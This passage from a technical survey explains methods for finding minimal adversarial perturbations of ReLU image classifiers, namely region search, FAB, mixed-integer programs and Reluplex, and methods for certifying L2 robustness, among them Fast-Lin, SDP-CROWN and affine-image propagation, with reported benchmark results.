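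Both exceptions were ten-layer MNIST networks. Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were on average 1.1% shorter on the normally trained network and 0.3% shorter on the other. On that second network, Carlini–Wagner found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images. The averages leave out those failures, so Croce and Hein count only the first network as a loss for the region search. For single images, Carlini–Wagner's perturbation was from 0.27 to 5.07 times as long as the region search's. For the deeper networks, the region search targeted only the class that DeepFool had reached, so it may have missed some shorter perturbations.

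Many of the poor results came from stopping too soon. Croce and Hein took 79 images on which Carlini–Wagner had found a perturbation shorter by more than 5% and ran the region search seven times, each time starting from its previous result. The average ratio of Carlini–Wagner's perturbation length to the region search's rose from 0.865 after the first run to 0.930 after the seventh, when the region search had the shorter perturbation on 24 of the images. One perturbation still became much shorter in the fifth run, which suggests that the search had not converged.

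### A simpler search with more starting points

The 2018 attack computed every constraint explicitly and solved the programs on a CPU with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The largest network it attacked had 10,240 hidden units, all in fully connected layers. Croce, Rauber and Hein replaced the solver and simplified the search in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*.

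The new version finds its own starting points instead of relying on another attack. It ranks the classes by their scores at the original input and takes the highest few after the correct one. For each of these classes, it finds the closest training image of that class that the network classifies correctly, then bisects the line segment from that image to the original to reach the decision boundary. It used five starting points for MNIST, 15 for traffic signs and three for CIFAR-10.

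From each start, the attack checks up to 400 or 500 regions, sampling each new point around the best changed input so far. It favours directions on the side facing the original input. The step length is u times r⁶ or r⁹, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With the sixth power, half of the steps are shorter than 1.6% of u. This search is much more local than the 2018 one and relies on the different starting points for variety. On the normally trained traffic-sign network, checking about 15 regions per start gave almost the same results as the full search.

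### Stopping early with a lower bound

Most regions contain nothing better than the best perturbation so far, and solving their programs to the end would be a waste of time. Duality gives a way to stop early. With z as the changed input, we can write the program for one region and one target class as:

minimise ½‖z − x‖₂²
subject to Az ≤ b,
and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Each row of A, with its entry in b, is one region or class inequality. We give each of these inequalities a multiplier in the vector μ, each upper pixel limit one in α, and each lower pixel limit one in β. All multipliers are at least zero. Now consider the expression

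½‖z − x‖₂² + μ·(Az − b) + α·(z − 1) − β·z,

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. If z satisfies the constraints, none of the three added terms is positive, so the expression is at most ½‖z − x‖₂². Its minimum over all z, allowed or not, is therefore a lower bound on the program's optimum.

To find that minimum, we set the gradient with respect to z to zero. This gives z = x − v, where v = Aᵀμ + α − β, and substituting it back gives the dual function:

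q(μ, α, β) = −½‖v‖₂² + v·x − μ·b − (α₁ + … + α_d).

The dual problem is to maximise q. Every value of q is a lower bound on the optimum of the original program, and the maximum equals that optimum if any z satisfies the constraints. So the solver can stop searching a region as soon as q exceeds ½u², because no adversarial perturbation there can be shorter than u. If the region contains no adversarial example for the target class, q can grow without limit, so it eventually exceeds ½u² and the solver can discard the region.

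In the one-input network, suppose the search has already found the perturbation of length 0.1 and is now checking the region of x = 0.5, where class B needs z ≥ 0.9. With a multiplier μ for this inequality and zero for the others, q = 0.4μ − ½μ². Its maximum, at μ = 0.4, is 0.08, which equals ½ × 0.4² for the true distance of 0.4. But the solver can stop once q exceeds ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. At μ = 0.02, one-twentieth of the optimal value, q is already 0.0078.

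Croce, Rauber and Hein omit the factor ½ from the program but keep it in the dual, and they describe the stopping test as comparing the dual value with u. It should be compared with ½u². Taken literally, their test would stop later than necessary for u below 2 and could discard a useful region for u above 2.

### Solving the dual without storing the constraints

The best values of α and β follow directly from μ. Let w = x − Aᵀμ. Then q is largest when

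αᵢ = max(0, wᵢ − 1) and βᵢ = max(0, −wᵢ).

Since z = w − α + β, this means z is w with every entry below 0 raised to 0 and every entry above 1 lowered to 1. The pixel limits therefore add almost no computation, and only μ is left to find.

The gradient of q with respect to μ is Az − b, the amount by which z violates each inequality. A gradient step raises the multipliers of violated inequalities and lowers the multipliers of those that hold strictly, and the solver resets any negative multiplier to zero. The attack uses accelerated gradient steps, each of which starts from a point slightly further along the direction of the previous move. For a smooth function like q, the error after k steps then falls in proportion to 1/k², compared with 1/k for ordinary gradient steps.

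These steps use A only to compute Az and Aᵀμ, which made large networks feasible. The largest network in the 2019 experiments had 2,883,593 units and took 3,072 input values per image. Its matrix A would have about 8.9 billion entries and take about 35 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Automatic differentiation, the standard tool for training networks, computes both products without storing the matrix. Each region constraint applies to the input of a hidden unit (or, with max-pooling, the difference between two such inputs), and within a region these inputs are affine functions of the pixels. Multiplying their derivatives by a vector of pixel changes takes one forward pass through the network with every ReLU fixed on or off. To compute Aᵀμ, we weight the left side of each inequality by its multiplier, add the results and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. This takes one forward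 and one backward pass, so the solver needs little more memory than the network.

Gradient steps converge slowly if some rows of A are much longer than others. Computing the length of every row would take too many passes, but rows from the same layer tend to have similar lengths, so Croce, Rauber and Hein measure ten rows per layer and rescale all of that layer's rows by the average length. They also give the class constraint extra weight so that the solver satisfies it sooner.

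The solver runs for at most 500 steps and often returns a z that slightly violates some constraints. The attack's results are still valid, because it runs the network on z and accepts z only if the decision has changed. If the decision has not changed, the attack moves further along the line from x through z, as long as the perturbation stays shorter than u. An inaccurate solution can still make the attack miss a good perturbation.

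Croce, Rauber and Hein put the total speed-up over the Gurobi version at about three orders of magnitude. The speed-up comes from a new algorithm, lower accuracy and a move from CPU to GPU, but they did not measure how much each change contributed.

### What the faster attack found under L2

The main test covered nine convolutional networks, three each for MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network was trained normally, one against L2 attacks and one against L-infinity attacks. Croce, Rauber and Hein ran each attack on 500 test images and computed robust accuracy at five L2 radii. The competing attacks included projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size and ran from 10,000 random starts per image. Carlini–Wagner ran for up to 100,000 iterations.

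The largest differences appeared on the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks. Without any perturbation, it classified 98.4% of the images correctly.

| L2 radius | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
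| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most accurate. At radius 2.0, an evaluation with PGD would have put the network's robust accuracy above 50%, when it was at most 3.2%. The normally trained network had a robust accuracy of 0.2% at the same radius, so L-infinity training added very little L2 robustness there. Earlier work combined the best results of eleven attacks on the L-infinity-trained network and still left 35% of images correctly classified at radius 1.5, compared with 25.8% for the region search alone.

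PGD also fails with longer runs. In a later test on the same network, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gave PGD 150 iterations instead of 40, with 100 starts, and it still left 57.8% of images correctly classified at radius 2.0. Croce and Hein attribute such failures to gradient masking, in which the gradient gives little useful information about where the decision boundary is. The region search also uses derivatives, but only to describe each region exactly, and it never relies on a path of small steps that each improve the loss.

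On the other networks, the region search was usually close to the best attack, and sometimes behind it:

- On the MNIST network trained against L2 attacks, it left 41.6% of images correctly classified at radius 2.5, while PGD left 36.6%. This was its largest defeat.
- On traffic signs, it matched or beat every other attack in all 15 tests, by up to 4.2 percentage points.
- On CIFAR-10, it was on average 0.60 points behind the best attack in each test, while Carlini–Wagner was 0.37 points behind. Its largest defeat there was 1.4 points.

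Croce, Rauber and Hein also attacked eight small networks whose training makes robustness easier to prove. The region search matched or beat the other attacks in 39 of 40 tests and trailed by one image in the remaining test.

The region search had no clear advantage on large networks. For the residual CIFAR-10 architecture with 2.88 million units, the test covered only 100 images, two networks and five radii. The region search won five of the ten comparisons with PGD, lost three and tied two, and the largest difference was three images. Carlini–Wagner gave no meaningful results with its default settings, so the comparison excludes it.

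The attack was also slow, taking 150 hours on one GPU for 500 CIFAR-10 images. Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours and DeepFool less than a minute. PGD took about 18 hours for each radius, so five radii would take 90 hours. The region search took 18 minutes per image, or about 0.9 seconds per region, with three starts and up to 400 regions per start.

### What an L1 or L-infinity version would need

According to both region-search papers, the method extends to L1 and L-infinity, but all their experiments use L2. The sampling still works for the other two norms, and so do the matrix products, since A does not depend on the norm. The fast solver does not work for them, because it relies on the squared L2 norm to turn any μ into a single z that changes gradually with μ.

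To see the difference, we replace ½‖z − x‖₂² with the L1 norm and keep z within the pixel limits. For a given μ, the lower bound is the minimum over these z of

‖z − x‖₁ + μ·(Az − b).

The minimisation can be done separately for each pixel. If entry i of Aᵀμ is between −1 and 1, the best zᵢ is the original xᵢ. If it is above 1, the best zᵢ is 0, and if it is below −1, the best zᵢ is 1. A small change in μ can therefore make a pixel jump from its original value to black or white.

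In the one-input network, where L1 and L-infinity are the same, the bound for z ≥ 0.9 is 0.4μ up to μ = 1 and 0.5 − 0.1μ after that. Its maximum is the correct distance, 0.4. Early stopping still works, now with u itself as the threshold. With a known perturbation of length 0.1, the solver can stop once μ exceeds 0.25. But z is 0.5 when μ is below 1 and 1 when μ is above 1, neither of which is the solution, 0.9. In the quadratic program, z = 0.5 + μ reaches 0.9 gradually.

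The L-infinity bound has similar jumps. Every pixel with a nonzero entry in Aᵀμ moves by a common amount or until it reaches 0 or 1, and that common amount can change suddenly with μ. Accelerated gradient steps lose their guarantee on functions with such kinks. An LP version could instead update z and μ together, which can still be done with only matrix products, or add a small quadratic term to smooth the objective. It could also use a general LP solver, but would lose much of the speed.

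Seck and colleagues built LiPPA, an L-infinity version that solves an LP in each region. They start from the mixed-integer program for the whole network and fix its 0/1 variables to the region's on/off pattern. The hidden units' outputs remain variables, so the constraints contain the network's own weights and LiPPA doesn't need to compute A.

LiPPA first solves the LP in the original input's region, as Bastani and colleagues did. It then takes gradient steps from the solution until it enters a new region and solves the LP there. It thus uses gradients rather than random sampling to choose regions. Seck and colleagues report that, within seconds, LiPPA found adversarial examples that a mixed-integer solver missed in a much longer time. Their tests used small MNIST networks, so they don't show whether an LP version could handle networks with millions of units.

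### Region search since 2019

For large image classifiers, Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which needs less computation, soon overtook the quadratic programs. FAB also uses the affine formula at the current point, but it drops the region's boundaries. The only remaining constraints are one hyperplane and the pixel limits, and sorting solves this problem quickly in all three norms. If the solution lies in another region, FAB computes a new formula there and continues.

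On the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, FAB with 100 starts left 12.2% of images correctly classified at L2 radius 1.5, compared with 25.8% for the region search. At radius 2.0, the figures were 0.2% and 3.2%. Over 30 L2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average robust accuracy was 35.6% with FAB and 37.0% with the region search. FAB took about 1.6 seconds per MNIST image. Croce and Hein left the region search out of their tests on a subset of ImageNet because it hardly scaled to networks of that size. The region search's public code was last updated in August 2020, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

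Later work on regions moved towards small networks, with the aim of measuring their robustness exactly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, search for L-infinity adversarial examples by fixing a few ReLUs on or off at a time. A fast relaxation on the GPU gives a lower bound on the margin for all inputs with those settings. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example has those settings, so the attack can discard many regions at once. It concentrates on the settings with the lowest bounds.

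A second part of the attack works near inputs that almost change the decision. It leaves free the ReLUs whose states differ among these inputs, fixes the others, and gives the smaller problem to a mixed-integer solver. This resembles the local sampling in the region search, but one solve covers many regions. On the second MNIST network, the guided search alone found 6 adversarial examples, and adding the local part raised the number to 31.

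Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 3,200 images, drawn from six networks, on which strong gradient attacks had failed and which a verifier had failed to prove safe. The attack found adversarial examples for 88 of them, compared with 56 for a mixed-integer solver with the same one-hour limit. On the second MNIST network, it took an average of 167 seconds per success, compared with 2,210 for the solver. Its 32 successes on that network lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the method is useful mainly for getting a very precise figure. Zhang and colleagues later added it to α,β-CROWN, a tool for proving that networks are robust.

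The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) groups both region-search papers with other methods that move through linear regions and optimise in each. Recent methods often have a different goal, such as finding the input that maximises a network's output. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) does this by solving an LP in the current region, stepping slightly past the solution in the same direction, and solving another LP in the region it enters. This step picks one neighbouring region without listing the others.

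The follow-up *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the LPs with gradient steps because solving one LP per region becomes too slow on larger networks. One variant calculates the distance to the next region boundary and adjusts the step length accordingly. The gradient methods overtook the LP-based search as the networks grew. These networks had random initial weights and the task was not to find a nearby adversarial example, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks. Like FAB's advantage over the region search, it suggests that on large networks, many quick steps can find better solutions than fewer exact ones.

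## How is the closest adversarial example found exactly, and what does L2 do to the bounds?

A mixed-integer program can find the closest adversarial example and prove that no closer one exists, because it describes every linear region of the network at once. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and the solver chooses these values together with the perturbation. The region search can also find the closest example, but it cannot prove that no closer one exists.

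### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

Let t be the number that enters a ReLU and h = max(0, t) the number that leaves it. Suppose we know that t always lies between a lower bound m and an upper bound M, with m < 0 < M. Tjeng and colleagues then replace the "or" in the ReLU condition with a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ t
- h ≤ M·a
- h ≤ t − m(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0. The fourth reduces to t ≥ m, which we already know. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = t, the first requires t ≥ 0, and the third reduces to the known bound t ≤ M. Each value of a therefore reproduces one side of the "or".

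A unit with m ≥ 0 is always on, so h = t and it needs no 0/1 variable. A unit with M ≤ 0 is always off, so h = 0. Only the remaining units, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, make the problem combinatorial.

To find the closest adversarial example for a target class l across the whole network, we minimise the norm of z − x, where x is the original input and z is the changed one. The constraints are Bastani and colleagues' conditions for the weighted sums and the target class, the four inequalities for every unstable ReLU, and the pixel limits. We encode the norm as we did within one linear region, so the problem is an MILP under L1 and L-infinity and an MIQP under L2, with the same 0/1 variables in every norm. An attacker who will accept any new class can solve one program per class, or solve a single program that uses one more 0/1 variable per class to select the largest competing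 score.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. The solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting relaxation is an LP or a convex QP, and its optimum is a lower bound on the distance. The solver then picks a ReLU and splits the problem into one subproblem with a = 0 and another with a = 1. It keeps splitting, discarding any subproblem that has no solution or whose lower bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

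The two-input network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) illustrates the steps. The input is x = (0.4, 0.2), and class B requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5. Over all valid inputs, both units receive numbers between −1 and 1. The table gives the optimum of each relaxed subproblem.

| Fixed variables | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
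| a₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ = 1, a₁ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| a₂ = 1, a₁ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.354 | 0.35 |

The first relaxation gives no useful bound. At the original input it allows h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.6, although the true values are 0 and 0.2, so class B seems to win without any perturbation. After two splits, the fourth row gives the closest adversarial example. The solver doesn't need to split the case a₂ = 0, because the lower bound for that case already exceeds the distance to this example. The search solves five programs in each norm.

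Tighter bounds on t can remove the need for a search. If we know the L-infinity perturbation of size 0.15, we can restrict z₁ to 0.25–0.55 and z₂ to 0.05–0.35. The first unit then receives at most −0.1, so it is always off. The second receives between −0.1 and 0.5. With these bounds, the first relaxation already gives 0.15.

### How much the bounds matter in practice

Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with interval arithmetic, which takes the worst end of each input's range for each weight. If a unit is still unstable, they solve linear programs to tighten its bounds. To see what each part of the method contributed, they removed one part at a time and checked an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

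| Version | Average time per image | Average subproblems in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs only, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed over all valid images, not only those within the budget | 58 s | 650 |
| Bounds replaced by a symmetric range around zero | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

With the full method, more than 95% of images needed no branching, and only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable on average. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The largest network tested, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,900 of them unstable. It took 15 seconds per image, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. The number of unstable ReLUs predicts running time much better than network size does.

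All these tests used L-infinity budgets. A budget of 0.1 limits every pixel to a narrow range, which is why so many units are stable.

In 2017, the leading exact method was Reluplex, an extension of the simplex method for linear programs. It handles ReLU conditions separately from the linear ones and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Tjeng and colleagues found minimum distances for small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex did. The comparison covers only L-infinity, the one norm for which Reluplex results were available, so it doesn't show how fast the MIQP is.

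The exact solver also showed how many adversarial examples PGD had missed. Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different L-infinity budget, and determined whether an adversarial example existed for every MNIST test image. The table shows the share of images that each method could make the networks misclassify.

| Budget | PGD | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
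| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the largest budget, PGD missed one in five of the vulnerable images. It failed most often when the closest adversarial example was only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network with many such examples would seem robust when tested with PGD, even though it wasn't. Their analysis of these failures used a single random start per image, and more starts would probably have found some of the examples it missed.

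### Why Reluplex could handle L1 but not L2

Reluplex only determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so finding the minimum distance requires bisection. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, starting from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack and bisecting to a tolerance of 0.001.

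The original Reluplex supported only L-infinity, whose budget consists of linear inequalities. Carlini and colleagues added L1 by writing each absolute value with a ReLU:

|δ| = max(0, 2δ) − δ.

This added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had fewer than 100. The extra ReLUs were avoidable, because a budget only limits the sum of the absolute values from above, and the linear inequalities of the L1 program already do that. Part of the L1 slowdown therefore came from the encoding, not the norm. The L1 searches also began further from the answer. Bisection needs 13 rounds from their average starting distance of 7.55, compared with six from the average L-infinity starting distance of 0.063.

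The same trick doesn't work for L2, because Reluplex handles only linear relations and ReLUs, which together can express only functions made of finitely many linear pieces. The absolute value has two such pieces, but δ² is curved everywhere. A polytope can approximate the L2 ball to any chosen accuracy, but the minimum distance would then be approximate too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also notes that Reluplex doesn't extend easily to general p-norms. An MIQP solver avoids the approximation because it accepts the squares directly.

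Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches for each combination of norm and training method. The distances below are averages over the searches that finished.

| Training | Norm | Finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

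The attack usually came close to the minimum distance, but in many cases the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one it had found. On the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, though it reduced the distance in seven of them. An attack alone could not have established either result, since a larger distance might only have meant that the attack had become less effective.

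### Minimum L1 distances with a tighter encoding

The four inequalities for a ReLU use only the total t, not the inputs that produced it. For h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input (1, 0) gives t = 0 and an output of 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5. Since both inputs are at most 1, the output can't exceed x₁ or x₂. Adding h₁ ≤ x₁ and h₁ ≤ x₂ lowers the upper bound at this point to 0, the true output.

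Treating every input separately in this way gives the tightest relaxation of a single unit over a box. But it takes either exponentially many inequalities or an extra variable for each input of each unit, which slows every subproblem. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* describes a compromise that divides each unit's inputs into a few groups with similar weights and treats each group's sum separately. With one group, this is the usual relaxation.

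The 2021 tests included the search for the smallest L1 perturbation on MNIST networks with two hidden layers. The target was the class with the second-highest score, and the time limit was one hour. The table shows how many problems each version solved and, in brackets, the average time on problems that all three versions solved.

| Units per hidden layer | Usual encoding | Two groups | Four groups |
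|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |
| 75 | 16 (547 s) | 37 (310 s) | 31 (424 s) |
| 100 | 7 (711 s) | 13 (573 s) | 10 (778 s) |

The fixed-budget form was easier. For the largest of these networks and an L1 budget of 5, the usual encoding solved 38 of 100 problems and the version with two groups solved 59, although that test used random target classes. The paper attributes the greater difficulty of the minimum-norm form to its unbounded input domain. In that form the distance is a variable, so no budget limits the inputs in advance. The encoding needs finite bounds m and M for every unstable unit, and wider bounds make more units unstable and weaken the relaxation.

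Using a known adversarial example to limit the search helps less under L1 than under L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 0.08 confines every pixel to a narrow range. An L1 limit of 6.5 restricts only the total change, so any single pixel can still go from black to white, as it can under an L2 limit above 1. A method benefits from such a limit only if it accounts for how the norm restricts the pixels jointly, which interval arithmetic does not do.

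### A quadratic program that gives a lower bound

For larger networks, exact search takes too long, and a proven lower bound on the distance may be the best available result. Solving only the first relaxation of the MIQP gives one. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, we can eliminate it from the four inequalities, which leaves three:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t and h ≤ M(t − m)/(M − m).

The pairs (t, h) that satisfy the constraints form a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Minimising the sum of squared changes under these constraints is a convex QP, and the square root of its optimal value is a lower bound on the L2 distance. Under L1 and L-infinity, the same relaxation is an LP.

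The bounds m and M must hold for every input that the proof covers. We can choose a radius r, compute m and M for inputs within r, and solve the QP. Any adversarial example within r satisfies the QP's constraints, so the distance to the closest adversarial example is at least the smaller of r and the QP's result.

The QP's lower bound depends heavily on the choice of r. In the one-input network with f_A = 0.9 and f_B = max(0, x) + 10 max(0, 0.45 − x), the closest adversarial example to x = 0.5 is 0.1 away. The QP gives a lower bound of 0 with r = 0.2, about 0.026 with r = 0.12, and the exact distance with r = 0.1.

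Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds in all three norms for small MNIST networks. One of their methods, Fast-Lin, needs no solver. It replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line parallel to the upper edge, so a formula based on the dual norm gives the range of every unit. The table compares Fast-Lin with their tightest relaxation on a network with 20 units per layer.

| Norm | Fast-Lin | Tightest relaxation | Distance found by attack | Relaxation as share of attack |
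|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.93 | 4.68 | 11.48 | 41% |
| L2 | 0.628 | 0.918 | 1.196 | 77% |
| L-infinity | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0806 | 40% |

For L-infinity, Reluplex gave the true minimum of 0.0777, so most of the gap in that row comes from the relaxation, not the attack. The L2 bound came closest to the attack. On a three-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, the best relaxation that was still feasible reached only 24% of the attack's distance under L2 and 16% under each of the other norms.

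### What ranges miss about an L2 ball

Suppose the first layer has two units that receive

t₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ and t₂ = δ₁ − δ₂,

and the budget is 1. Each pixel can change by −1 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for both units. Under L-infinity this is exact, since the pixels vary independently and (1, 1) is an allowed perturbation. Under L2 it is too wide, because (1, 1) has length √2. The dual norm gives the correct range, which is −√2 to √2.

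Even when the range for each unit is correct, the two ranges together allow pairs of values that cannot occur. Under L2, t₁² + t₂² = 2(δ₁² + δ₂²) ≤ 2, so the possible pairs form a disc of radius √2. The two ranges allow every pair in a square around that disc, with corners at distance 2 from the centre. In n dimensions, the corners of the box enclosing a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image.

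This loss can also occur under L-infinity. In the example, the possible L-infinity pairs satisfy |t₁| + |t₂| ≤ 2, which is a diamond inside the square. But if each unit receives the change from only one pixel, the ranges match the L-infinity box exactly, while under L2 they still lose the factor of √n.

### SDP-CROWN

Most verifiers that scale to large networks use bound propagation. They replace each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and combine these, layer by layer, into one linear bound on the margin between two classes. α-CROWN, a leading method of this kind, also adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound. It chooses the bounds on each ReLU from that unit's range, so they must hold for combinations of values that an L2 ball does not allow.

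Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, tighten the bounds for L2. The idea is easiest to see with n units that each receive one pixel's change, where we want a lower bound on −max(0, δ₁) − … − max(0, δ_n). Since max(0, δᵢ) = ½δᵢ + ½|δᵢ|, this sum equals

−½(δ₁ + … + δ_n) − ½‖δ‖₁.

Bounds that treat each unit separately use |δᵢ| ≤ ε and replace the second term with −½nε. In an L2 ball, however, ‖δ‖₁ is at most √n·ε, so −½√n·ε is also a valid replacement. With n = 2 and ε = 1, this raises the lower bound on the sum from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum.

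For balls around other points, SDP-CROWN derives the constant term from a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. A full SDP for a layer of n units uses about n² products of pairs of units, and its running time grows roughly as n³. SDP-CROWN needs only one extra number per layer, and any positive value gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune it with gradient steps.

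In later layers, SDP-CROWN needs a new ball or ellipsoid around the values the units can take. These enclosures stay tight only if the network has a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to have small Lipschitz constants. The table gives the share of 200 images that each method certified as robust, with an upper limit from PGD.

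| Network | L2 radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5% | 49% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

The last network has about 65,000 units, and SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of networks. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants took about a second and certified 77% on the large MNIST network and 47.5% on the large CIFAR-10 network. SDP-CROWN's gain over this method is much smaller than its gain over α-CROWN. On the fully connected network, a full SDP certified 53%, almost the upper limit, but took about 18 minutes per image.

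Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as very effective under L-infinity and surprisingly poor under L2, but their experiments cover only L2 and so don't test this contrast. Weng and colleagues compare norms on the same networks, and their figures show no such disadvantage for L2. The factor of √n does introduce error, but that doesn't mean L2 bounds are always looser than L-infinity bounds.

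### Affine-image propagation

SDP-CROWN has difficulty with networks whose training did not limit the Lipschitz constant. A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, let

t₁ = δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ and t₂ = δ₁ − 0.1δ₂,

with an L2 budget of 1. The possible pairs form a thin ellipse on which t₁ − t₂ = 0.2δ₂ is never more than 0.2. SDP-CROWN's enclosure is a disc of radius √2, where t₁ − t₂ can reach 2, ten times the true maximum. The ranges of the two units, each about −1 to 1, don't rule this out.

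In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues added the missing constraint in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. It requires the values entering a layer's ReLUs to be the layer's weighted sums of some point in the previous layer's ball or ellipsoid. In the first layer, this describes the possible values exactly. In later layers, the only errors come from earlier layers.

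Enforcing the constraint exactly would require a large SDP, because the proof requires an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The new method avoids this SDP by using the matrix's largest row sum of absolute values as the limit, after rescaling the rows and columns to make that sum as small as possible. The matrix for a convolutional layer is mostly zeros, so a GPU can compute these sums quickly. The method also chooses the slopes of the linear bounds freely, whereas the original SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

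The table shows results on five networks without limits on the Lipschitz constant. Among earlier methods, SDP-CROWN did best on every network except the fourth, where BICCOS did best. BICCOS combines branch and bound with extra linear constraints.

| Network | L2 radius | Best earlier method | Affine-image | With branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
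| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

With branch and bound, the method took 7 to 49 seconds per image and came within 2 to 14.5 percentage points of the upper limit. On these networks, Chiu and colleagues applied the new constraint only to the first layer, where the input is still an exact ball. Without branch and bound, the gain was only 2 to 11.5 points on networks with small Lipschitz constants, where the old enclosures were already tight.

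### What is provably hard

Exact search is NP-hard for ReLU networks in every norm. To show this, we can encode a 3-SAT formula as a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each true/false variable. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up xᵢ for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. It also computes |2xᵢ − 1| for every input, which takes two ReLUs. No term can exceed 1, and they all equal 1 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network can therefore give class B at least a tie exactly when the sum of the terms reaches the number of terms. Deciding whether any valid input reaches class B, at any distance, is then as hard as 3-SAT. The argument doesn't depend on distance, so it holds for every norm.

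Approximating the distance can be hard too. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to estimate the minimum L1 distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of hidden units and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

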